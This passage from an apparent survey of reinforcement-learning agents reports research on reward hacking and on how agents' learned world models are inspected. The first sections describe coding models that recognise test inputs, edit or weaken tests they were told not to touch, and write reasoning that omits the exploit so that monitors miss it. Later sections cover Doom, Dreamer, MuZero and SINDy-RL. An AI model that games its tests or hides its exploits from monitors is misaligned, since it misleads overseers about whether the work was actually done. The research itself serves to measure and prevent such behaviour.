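A model can also write code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected output. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering tests to contradict the task's description. For example, the task might be to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, while a test passes only if the function says 7 is not prime. Models had instructions to follow the description and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as an exploit.

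When one expected value in the tests was changed, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of tasks based on real software projects but only 2.9 percent of short programming puzzles. When the tests instead required two contradictory results, it passed 54 percent of the software tasks. The 54 percent figure is better evidence of deliberate exploitation, because a model working on a large project might adapt its code to one altered test without noticing the conflict, but no straightforward solution can satisfy two contradictory tests. OpenAI's models used several methods to pass, including recognising the tests, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade.

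Ordinary training can produce the same behaviour. In a code-repair experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models soon passed nearly all the visible tests, while their accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32 percent. Meanwhile, more and more of their answers were lookup tables of expected outputs.

It is hard to know in advance whether a set of tests is strong enough. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used language models to attack 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In 22.4 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8 percent. As with the Oracle in NetHack, a more capable agent may exploit a task that a weaker one could not.

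### Loopholes planted for counting

Counting exploits usually requires somebody to judge what the agent was doing. Researchers can avoid this by planting the loophole themselves. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a mock file system to text games such as Wordle. They hid a file containing the answer in some games and put a bug in the code of others. Their program automatically records when an agent opens the file or uses the bug.

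Across 12 models, agents used the hidden answer in 12.7 percent of trials and the bug in 34.8 percent. With two further loopholes in two-player games included, the average was 17.2 percent. Exploitation generally became more common as the games got harder. In Wordle, a model that had opened the file once almost always did so again in later games. The counts are consistent and need no judge, but they do not distinguish an agent that opens the file while looking around from one that went searching for the answer.

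*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a training environment with a deliberate loophole. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it also submits the test that checks its answer, so it can weaken the test instead of solving the puzzle. A second test, which the model can't change, measures whether it solved the puzzle. Researchers can therefore compare the written reward with the true one automatically, which the people who trained the CoastRunners boat could not do. Models that were able to solve the puzzles switched to weakening the test, and this behaviour carried over to more realistic programming tasks.

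In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) built multi-step tasks with naturally occurring shortcuts and logged every file the agents read or changed. The 13 models tested had exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but relied more on imitating examples afterwards, had a rate of 0.6 percent. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages models to exploit shortcuts, although the two models also differ in other parts of their later training.

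These rates don't measure how often models exploit their tests in everyday use, because that depends on how easy a loophole is to find and how hard the task is to solve honestly.

### How often the reasoning reveals the exploit

A game agent leaves no written account of why it acted. People discovered that the boat was circling in a lagoon by watching it, and then had to work out why circling earned reward. A coding agent leaves a log of its commands and a written record of its reasoning, and other models can read thousands of both. A complete log shows which files the agent opened, but the written reasoning is another output of the network, and ordinary training on test results does not check its accuracy.

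Coding models sometimes state openly in their reasoning how they plan to avoid solving the task. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent asked to repair a security flaw. Before editing anything, it wrote that it would look for the original fix in the project's history, and it then followed that fix almost line by line. Among models with visible reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of exploit episodes, often presented as a way to save time. The other 28 percent had no explicit rationale, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed them.

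Yan and Hewitt provide the best recent evidence that a model's reasoning can omit the real cause of its behavior. They trained two copies of each of three models on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a flawed reward. On programming problems, the flawed reward favored solutions that passed some tests but not all. Models trained on it produced such solutions 59 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 15 percent for the correctly trained copies. In two other tasks, the flawed reward favored exceeding a word limit or preferring one company's answers, and models trained on it did so at least 93 percent of the time.

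A monitor, another language model, read the task and the reasoning but not the final output. It flagged only 18 percent of the exploits on average over the three tasks. In the word-limit task, some models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote three times as much. The correctly trained copies make this strong evidence because they show that the reward caused the behaviour. However, the programming task is a little artificial. A model rewarded for partly wrong code could become a worse programmer without adopting any strategy that could appear in its reasoning.

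The figures of 72 and 18 percent differ partly because the two exploits need different amounts of planning. Finding a fix in a project's history takes several decisions, which the model often writes down as it makes them, while writing too much takes no planning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models often reveal exploits that need several steps of reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the term "implicit reward hacking" for cases where plausible reasoning hides the exploit. Training a model against a monitor can also make its reasoning less informative.

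Monitors that also read the model's actions catch more exploits, but they still miss many in large projects. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, monitors that read transcripts caught 86 to 89 percent of exploits in short puzzles and 42 to 65 percent in the larger software tasks.

A model may describe an exploit frankly without faithfully explaining why it behaved that way. These studies mostly check whether the text mentions the exploit, not whether changing the text would change the behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, come closer to testing this. They kept a model's weights fixed while a second model repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to earn more reward. In three non-programming tasks, instructions that led to frequent exploits described them more consistently than did the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement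 learning. Deleting those descriptions reduced the exploits, so the text was part of the cause. However, the researchers chose exploits that need no written reasoning, and in most runs they asked the second model to look for exploits.

### Repairing the environment or the policy

The most direct fix is to remove opportunities to cheat. Zhang and colleagues deleted the leaked history and leftover code and protected the test files. Thaman restricted file access, checked intermediate steps and graded more strictly. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Zhong and colleagues nearly eliminated successful exploits by hiding the tests, but models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of this loss and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code that recognised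 the tests.

Such repairs may leave the policy's tendencies unchanged. Ludwig and colleagues compared cutting off internet access with adding an instruction to work independently. The table shows the range across their three models, as a percentage of runs.

| Internet | Told to work independently | Tried a shortcut | Solved the task with a shortcut's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 60.7–90.1 | 35.7–72.1 |
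| No | No | 58.7–91.0 | 15.2–26.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 9.8–14.2 | 2.9–5.7 |
| No | Yes | 9.4–13.7 | 2.9–6.6 |

Without internet access, the models tried to take shortcuts about as often but succeeded less. Some shortcuts remained because a model can also write out a fix it remembers from training, and no change to the environment can prevent that.

The instruction worked much better, although it changed neither the environment nor the weights. Zhong and colleagues also found that stricter wording reduced cheating on puzzles with contradictory tests. Under the strictest wording, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 92 to 1 percent, but o3's fell only to 33 percent. On the software tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54 to 9 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. In Roth and colleagues' games, some models kept exploiting loopholes even when the prompt explicitly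 forbade it.

Other repairs change the policy through training. Yan and Hewitt had a language model examine attempts with different rewards and guess what was being rewarded, then included that guess in the prompt during training. This raised the monitor's score by 24 or 42 points out of 100, depending on the measure. The training methods in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* also made models state their shortcuts more often. Neither approach was meant to stop the exploits, which continued in the code-repair experiment.

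Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried to remove the exploit itself. They added two sets of parameters to a model and trained it on the Countdown puzzles with a detector that recognised only one of three kinds of exploit. Attempts that the detector flagged could change only one set, which the researchers deleted after training. They also trained the remaining set on programming problems without the loophole. Hilton's team had to search a trained CoinRun network for its buzzsaw channel, whereas this method is designed to put the unwanted behaviour in a chosen set of parameters during training.

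Before the deletion, the model exploited the test in up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterwards it almost never did, and when no loophole was available, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. Penalising flagged attempts instead eliminated the kind of exploit the detector recognised, but the model learned another kind that the detector missed and used it in about 26 percent of attempts.

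## Agents that learn a neural world model

An agent with a learned world model predicts what will happen after each action. These predictions come from a known part of the network, and people can watch them if they are images. They provide a different kind of record from a coding model's written reasoning, which can omit the real cause of what the model does.

### A Doom agent that practised in its own predictions

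In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a task from the shooting game Doom. The agent must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. It earns a reward of 1 for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. To solve the task, it must survive more than 750 steps on average over 100 games.

The agent has three parts:

- An image compressor turns each frame into a code of 64 numbers, and can turn a code back into an image. It has about 4.4 million parameters.
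- A recurrent predictor, which keeps a memory from step to step, takes the current code and the agent's action and predicts the next code. It also predicts whether the agent is about to die. It has about 1.7 million parameters.
- A controller multiplies the code and the predictor's memory by a set of weights to choose an action. It has 1,088 parameters.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained the compressor on the frames, then the predictor on the resulting codes and actions. The controller trained on the predictor's simulation instead of the real Doom. It chose an action, the predictor supplied the next code, and this repeated until the predictor indicated that the agent had died. An evolutionary search called CMA-ES tried many settings of the controller's weights and drew each new batch from around the settings that had kept the agent alive longest. This kind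 of search needs only the total score of each game.

Because the compressor can decode the predicted codes, people can watch the imagined game and play it. The predictor learned that walls stop the player and that several fireballs can be in the air at once, each on its own path. It could not keep track of how many monsters there were.

The controller's weights would fit on a few pages, but they are much harder to read than the decision tree that played Pong, because each weight multiplies a learned number with no predefined meaning. In the online version of the article, readers can move a slider for each number in the code and see how the picture changes. The predictor's memory has no picture of its own, yet adding it to the controller's inputs in a car-racing task with the same design raised the average score from 632 to 906, where 900 counts as solving the task.

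### Monsters that would not fire

In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing, sometimes for a whole game. It could also move in a way that made a fireball vanish as it started to form, but neither trick works in Doom itself.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why a controller can learn to exploit the predictor's errors. First, the predictor is only an approximation, and it is most often wrong in situations far from its training data. If a mistake there helps the agent survive, the search will favour controllers that reach it. Second, the controller receives the predictor's memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. The controller can therefore learn to steer that memory towards states in which no fireballs appear.

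Dharna and colleagues class this as an exploit of the environment, but the predictor, unlike a hand-written simulator, has no rule for fireballs that anyone could correct. The flaw was still easy to see. The imagined score looked excellent, but anyone who knows Doom would notice in the decoded game that the monsters had stopped firing.

The remedy was to make the imagined game less predictable. The predictor outputs a weighted mixture of possible next codes, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draws from it are. The program raises each weight to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the predictor gives a weight of 10 percent to a monster firing and 90 percent to nothing happening, the monster fires 10 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 1.3 it fires about 16 percent of the time, at 0.5 about 1 percent, and at 0.1 about once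 in 3.5 billion draws. A higher temperature also makes the fireballs' paths more erratic.

The table shows the average number of steps survived, with standard deviations.

| Temperature | Imagined game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
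| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The controllers that scored highest in the learned model did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the real score was well above the 820 of the best earlier entry on the task's public leaderboard. At 1.30, the real score fell, but the agent's survival time varied less.

In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber again say that a higher temperature helps to stop the controller from exploiting the model. This is probably part of the explanation, but at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to exploit or learn from. Results at the low end of the temperature range therefore reflect a bad simulator more than exploitation by the controller. The imagined scores also fall steadily as the temperature rises,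 so it took tests in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggested a loop in which the agent plays the real game with its current controller, the predictor learns from the new experience, and the controller trains again in the improved predictor.

### How Dreamer learns from imagined sequences

The Dreamer series of agents works in roughly this way. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3, which has a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates the return. All three learn from stored experience while the agent continues to play.

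At each step, the world model does the following:

1. It updates its memory using the previous code and action.
2. It guesses the next code from the memory alone, before the new observation arrives.
3. It encodes the observation to get the actual code.
4. From the memory and the code, it predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue, and tries to rebuild the observation.

Training brings the guessed code and the actual code closer together. Once the guesses are good enough, they can replace the observations and the model can run without the game.

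To practise, Dreamer starts from a remembered situation and imagines what happens next. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and they repeat this for 16 steps. The critic then learns to predict the return from each imagined state, using the target

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, and $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the target relies on later imagined steps instead of the critic. The actor makes actions more probable when they lead to a higher return than the critic estimated.

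When Dreamer plays the real game, its actor responds to the current state without looking ahead. Running the world model forward from the moment the agent turns left shows what the model predicts, but the agent did not compute that prediction to choose the turn. During training, imagined futures shaped the actor's weights, which are as hard to read as a PPO policy's.

Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 outperformed PPO in all eight groups of tasks that Hafner and colleagues tried, which included more than 150 tasks. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Every copy they trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps.

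### Minecraft without playing Minecraft

The current version, Dreamer 4, learned to get diamonds without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A world model with 2 billion parameters first learned to predict the video, then the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining particular items. The policy then practised inside the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. The penalty probably also keeps the policy out of situations that the recordings never covered, where the model is more likely to be wrong.

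Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new random world. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of them and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. An agent that was built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and only imitated the human players made the pickaxe in 11 percent. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

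The world model can't read the task, although the part of the network that handles the task can read the world model's state. The model's predictions therefore depend on the agent's actions and not directly on its goal. The researchers also trained the model to predict video from ordinary stretches of play, because training it on stretches selected for the player's success could make it too optimistic. Without these precautions, a predicted video of the agent finding a diamond might reflect the request for a diamond more than the likely result of the agent's actions.

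A person also played inside Dreamer 4's world model in real time and could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. In the larger version of Oasis, a rival model, the player could complete 5. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

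Sixteen tasks is a small sample, and a player can finish a wall despite many small errors. But a human player takes actions that the trained policy might never take, so this is a tougher check than watching the policy's own imagined games. Such checks will matter more outside games. Embo (2026), a robotics company whose team includes people who worked on Dreamer, plans to have robots practise motor skills in imagined scenarios.

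### What a predicted video leaves out

DreamerV3's predictions can look convincing. Given five images and a list of actions, the model predicted the next 45 frames of a walk through a maze without seeing any of them. An inspector can compare such a video with the actual frames to find errors, such as a wall in the wrong place.

The actor, however, receives the codes and the memory as input, not the video. The decoder turns the codes and memory into pictures to train the world model. These pictures may blur details that the codes contain, and they may include objects that do not affect the actor's choices. If a picture includes a fireball, the world model represents the fireball, but the actor may not be avoiding it.

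DreamerV3's imagined sequences are short, at 16 steps. Its discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away keeps about 95 percent of its value. If the expected reward is the same at every step, only about 5 percent of the discounted return falls within the imagined sequence. The critic covers the rest with an estimate of return, which comes without pictures of the events behind it. A DQN's values present the same difficulty from the first step.

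Some agents, such as Dreamer-CDP, which Zenke Lab announced in 2026, learn a world model without reconstructing pixels. They avoid reconstruction because it can make an agent focus on visually striking details that don't matter to the task. To see what such a model predicts, an inspector would have to train a separate decoder.

### The ball that vanished from Pong

An agent that plays well may still have a bad world model. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied DreamerV3 and four other agents that alternate between playing the real game, updating a world model and training a policy with it. They trained each agent on Pong, froze its world model and had a separate PPO policy, trained on the real game, play inside it.

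The predicted videos looked consistent when the agents' own policies played. When the outsider played, the ball disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, and a paddle vanished. In one model, the paddle did not respond properly to the player's actions. An agent's policy and its world model develop together, so the policy mostly stays in situations that the model has learned to predict. Watching an agent imagine its own play therefore makes it seem to understand the game better than it does.

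Lu and colleagues then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's usual method. They tested each policy on real Pong, where the worst possible score is −21.

| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

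DreamerV3 was already a weak player here, but the other four went from winning easily to losing badly. The new policies may have exploited errors in the models, as the Doom controller did. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 26 Atari games with every model except DIAMOND, which needed too much compute. For each model, the new policies did worse than the original agents in at least 22 games, though the size of any one gap is uncertain because the researchers trained each agent only once.

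Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to win with such a poor model because the model mainly supplies extra practice close to what the agent is already doing, while fresh experience from the real game keeps correcting the model. They see this training as closer in spirit to model-free learning. To test the idea, they froze the models partway through training while the policies went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no clear pattern, so constant correction explains at best part of the agents' success.

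They also suspected that the models had too little incentive to learn about the ball. It covers only a few pixels, so a model that leaves it out still reproduces most of the screen. Their fix adds a separate penalty for errors in the ball's region:

$$L = \frac{\sum_p m_p (x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2}{\max(1, \sum_p m_p)}$$

Here $x_p$ and $\hat{x}_p$ are the real and predicted values of pixel $p$, and $m_p$ is 1 where the ball is and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the number of ball pixels keeps the ball's small size from making the penalty tiny.

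To test the penalty, the researchers trained new models with and without it on a fixed set of recordings, then trained policies on the images these models produced. The penalty raised scores in the real Pong game by 5.8 to 12 points for four of the models but did not help STORM, whose main fault was its response to actions. The best average score was still only −1.0. The gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the same scores. The penalty also requires someone to know in advance that the ball matters, just as someone had to know to remove the opponent from the SCoBot's inputs.

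### MuZero's model has no pictures

MuZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi with a model that does not predict what the board will look like. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's three functions. The first turns the current observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action and outputs the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes any hidden state and outputs action probabilities and a value.

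Unlike Dreamer's actor, MuZero plans before each move. It builds a tree of possible action sequences and, at each branch, explores the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, $Q$ is the action's estimated value so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $\pi$ is the network's own action probability. In a small search, $c$ is about 1.25. Actions that the search tries more often become more likely to be the move it plays.

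The second term favours actions to which the network gives a high probability. Suppose the search has tried action A 12 times and action B 4 times. Their estimated values are 0.5 and 0.6, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The formula gives A about 0.87 and B 0.65, so the search explores A again even though B has the higher estimated value so far.

An inspector can read the search tree to see which action sequences MuZero considered and what rewards it predicted for them, which is more than a DQN or Dreamer's actor offers. But each state in the tree is a list of numbers, and the network isn't trained to convert those numbers back into an image.

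In training, the program takes a stretch of real play, runs the model through the same actions, and compares three predictions with targets. The predicted reward should match the real one, the action probabilities should match how often the search tried each action, and the value should match later real rewards plus a later estimate from the search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition from one hidden state to the next has no target of its own.

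The model can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect these three quantities. This means it doesn't have to represent irrelevant scenery, but a household robot with such a model might also fail to represent a vase it was about to break, if breaking vases had never affected its reward.

### When a wrong model is good enough

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of when such a model is adequate. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, a model gives an updated value

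$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma v(S')\big]$$

where $A$ is the action that the policy chooses and $S'$ is the next state according to the model. This is called a Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same update in every state for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

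Suppose a door leads to a kitchen, but a model predicts that it leads to a garden. Going through the door earns no reward, both places have a value of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The real world and the model both give an update of 9, so the model is equivalent to the real world for these values despite its mistake. If a fire lowers the garden's value to 0, the real update is still 9 but the model's is 0, so the model is not equivalent for the new values.

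Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions to the sets can only shrink the class of equivalent models. If the sets are rich enough, only the true model remains. They also bound how quickly the class shrinks when the rewards are known. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a transition model has 1,900 free parameters. Requiring it to be right for 5 independent policies and 10 independent functions leaves at most 1,000 free, and using 20 independent functions instead leaves none.

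This resembles the theorem about general agents, in which competence at more goals determines more of the world model. It also explains why an agent trained on a single reward may have a model that is little use for answering other questions.

Grimm and colleagues see an advantage in allowing a model to be wrong about some transitions, because a network has limited capacity and predicting every transition is difficult and unnecessary in many problems. That seems right if the aim is a high score, but it is a drawback for inspection, because two models that support the same decisions may represent the environment quite differently.

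A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), applies the idea to MuZero. It considers only each policy's true value function, and He and colleagues cite its proof that a simplified version of MuZero's training loss limits how far the model can be from equivalence. But MuZero's data comes mostly from its own policies, so the proof doesn't establish how well the model evaluates others.

### Asking MuZero about unfamiliar play

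He and colleagues tested this on three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout. To test a model, they followed a chosen policy for a limited number of steps, added up the discounted rewards and compared the sum with the model's prediction for the same policy.

The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and they became less accurate as the policy differed more from the one that had collected the training data. A model like this can't reliably identify a much better policy, because such a policy usually differs a lot from the one that collected the data.

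MuZero's search favours familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate, and this reduces the damage from model errors. In all three tasks, MuZero scored substantially higher with search than when it simply followed its network's action probabilities. He et al. caution that some of the improvement may come from the value function, which the search also uses. They speculate that the model's main role may be to give the network a more powerful way of representing policies and values, since it supports only limited improvement by planning.

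This is a problem for anyone inspecting MuZero, because its model is worst at predicting what would happen if the agent did something it normally doesn't, and those predictions are the most useful ones for a safety check.

### Probes of IRIS and DIAMOND

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used probes to study the hidden layers of two image-generating world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout and Pong. IRIS cuts each frame into 16 pieces, represents each piece by one of 512 symbols, and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. DIAMOND produces the next frame by starting from noise and gradually removing it.

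Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game and read the true positions of the ball and paddles, and the Breakout score, from the console's memory. Zhang then trained linear probes to predict these numbers from each layer's activations. The table gives the results for the best layer in Breakout. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

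| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and score are uninformative about the models because a probe can read both from the raw screen. The ball is a better test because its position is much easier to read from IRIS and DIAMOND than from the pixels, although the vertical position remains rather imprecise. Small neural networks did somewhat better than linear probes, reaching 0.91 for the horizontal position in both models. In Pong, linear probes on the best layers scored 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

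The raw-pixel baseline may be too weak. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5, which suggests that the probes were overfitting, and a full screen has thousands of inputs they can overfit to. A probe designed to avoid overfitting might predict the ball's position from the pixels more accurately.

In IRIS, the part that turns images into symbols, which runs before any prediction, already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. The transformer raised this by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models how the game changes over time, which probes of single frames can't properly test. DIAMOND scored 0.98 in Zhang's study but still failed in the Pong tests of Lu and colleagues, perhaps because it is easier to locate the ball now than to predict where it will be after it hits a paddle.

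To check whether IRIS uses the information, Zhang shifted the activations of one middle layer along the direction a probe had found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is weak evidence for Zhang's conclusion that the model uses these representations, because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, the control that made the Sokoban experiments persuasive. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. Zhang ran this test only on IRIS and acknowledges that shifting activations along a single direction is a coarse intervention.

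In another test, Zhang replaced the 16 pieces of the Breakout screen one at a time. The piece covering the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted symbols. A world model has to predict the whole screen, including the score, so this result does not show that the agent uses the score to play. Zhang studied the world models, not the policies trained in them.

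### What the agent expects and why it acts

If a world model can be decoded, it shows what the agent predicts will follow from an action, which a value function can't show. The decoded Doom game showed that the controller's imagined score was high because the monsters would not fire.

Checking whether the expectation is true requires comparing it with the real environment. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic World Modeling* that vision researchers tend to judge world models by how realistic the images look, while reinforcement learning researchers judge them by whether they improve task performance. Neither test is enough for an inspector. The Pong models produced consistent videos for their own policies, and four of the five agents won easily, yet the models failed when someone else played. The comparison therefore has to include actions that the agent would not choose.

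Even accurate predictions from a world model don't explain a policy's actions. In Pong, a world model might correctly predict both the ball and the opponent while the actor responds only to the opponent. To find out, an experimenter could change only the part of the model's internal representation that encodes the ball and see whether the actor's behavior changes. Zhang measured how interventions changed the world model's predictions, not a policy's actions. MuZero's search tree partly explains a move, but it doesn't explain the network's action probabilities and values, which the search depends on.

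## Dynamics learned as equations or causal graphs

Dreamer and MuZero store what they have learned about their environment in neural networks, so an inspector has to decode or probe the model before checking it. Another approach is to learn the dynamics as short equations, which a person can read and compare with known physics.

### Finding the terms of an equation

A method called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) finds such equations in recorded data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy* (2022) used it to train agents in systems that behave like physical ones. Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues (2025), in *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, extended it to rewards and policies. The basic method has four steps:

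1. Record states and actions, and how fast each state variable is changing.
2. Build a library of candidate terms, such as powers, products and sines of the variables.
3. Use regression to find how much of each term best reproduces the recorded changes.
4. Delete every term with a coefficient below a chosen threshold, fit the rest again, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

In symbols, the method looks for

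$$\Xi^* = \arg\min_{\Xi}\ \lVert Y - \Theta(X)\,\Xi \rVert^2 + R(\Xi)$$

Here $X$ contains the recorded states and actions, $Y$ the rates of change, $\Theta(X)$ the value of every candidate term at every recorded moment, and $\Xi$ the coefficients. The penalty $R$ favours equations that, like most physical laws, have few terms.

### What a pendulum's equation explains

Take a pendulum of unit mass and length with a motor at its pivot, where an angle of 0 means hanging straight down. Suppose the first fit gives coefficients of −9.79 for the sine of the angle, 1.01 for the torque, 0.02 for the velocity and −0.01 for the cosine. A threshold of 0.1 removes the last two terms, and a second fit returns

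$$\text{acceleration} = -9.8\sin(\text{angle}) + \text{torque}$$

The same threshold would also delete real friction if its coefficient were only 0.05.

If the pendulum is at rest at an angle of 0.5 radians and the policy applies a torque of 2, the acceleration is $-9.8 \times 0.479 + 2 \approx -2.70$. After 0.05 seconds, the velocity is about $-2.70 \times 0.05 = -0.135$.

A reader can check every part of this prediction. Gravity contributes a torque of −4.70 and the motor contributes 2, so the pendulum falls back towards the bottom. Holding it still would take a motor torque of 4.70. On the Moon, where gravitational acceleration is 1.62 m/s² instead of 9.8, the motor's torque of 2 would push the pendulum upwards.

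The equation doesn't explain why the policy chose a torque of 2. If the task is to bring the pendulum to rest at the bottom, 2 is sensible because it slows the fall. If the task is to swing the pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, −2 would be better because it adds energy by pushing the pendulum the way it is already falling. A reader can judge the action against either goal, but can't tell from the equation which goal the policy learned or what torque it would choose at an angle of 0.6, because that information is in the policy's weights.

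### Practising inside the equations

SINDy-RL predicts the next state directly instead of the rate of change. For the pendulum, the next velocity would be the current velocity minus 0.49 times the sine of the angle plus 0.05 times the torque. To swing a pole upright on a moving cart, training goes as follows:

1. The cart moves at random for 8,000 steps, or 80 seconds.
2. The program fits 20 models to different samples of the data, leaving some terms out of each library, and takes the median of each coefficient.
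3. PPO trains a neural policy for 40 updates inside the resulting equations, with 4,000 simulated steps per update.
4. The policy controls the original system for 1,000 steps, the program refits the equations, and training returns to step 3.

Each round therefore uses 160,000 steps simulated with the equations and only 1,000 in the original system. Refitting is needed because the first equations were fitted to data from random movement, which rarely brings the pole near the top. They put the balance point in slightly the wrong place, and a policy trained only on them would have steered the pole there.

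Zolman and colleagues tested SINDy-RL on five simulated tasks and compared it with PPO trained in the original simulator. The table covers four of them.

| Task | Reduction in steps in the original simulator | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a cart | About 100-fold | Similar to PPO |
| Swim with a three-segment body | 50-fold | Best agent nearly 30% better than PPO's best |
| Rotate a cylinder to reduce drag | About 20-fold | Drag cut by 8.7%, against 8.9% for the best PPO agent |
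| Protect a wing from a gust | About 14-fold | Median agent matched PPO's |

The fifth task, steadying the flow around three cylinders, also showed a saving of between 10-fold and 100-fold. The savings matter most when the simulator is slow. One step of the wing simulation took about 45 seconds on four graphics processors, while one step with the equations took a few milliseconds, so training took 14 hours instead of 185.

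Results varied between training runs. On the single cylinder, the better half of the agents eventually beat the best PPO agent, but the bottom quarter did poorly. Zolman and colleagues blame the poor results on unlucky starting weights combined with equations that diverge early in training and give the policy misleading rewards.

### Reading the learned equations

An earlier version of the paper, *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024), gives the equations for the cart and pole in full. The two for velocity are

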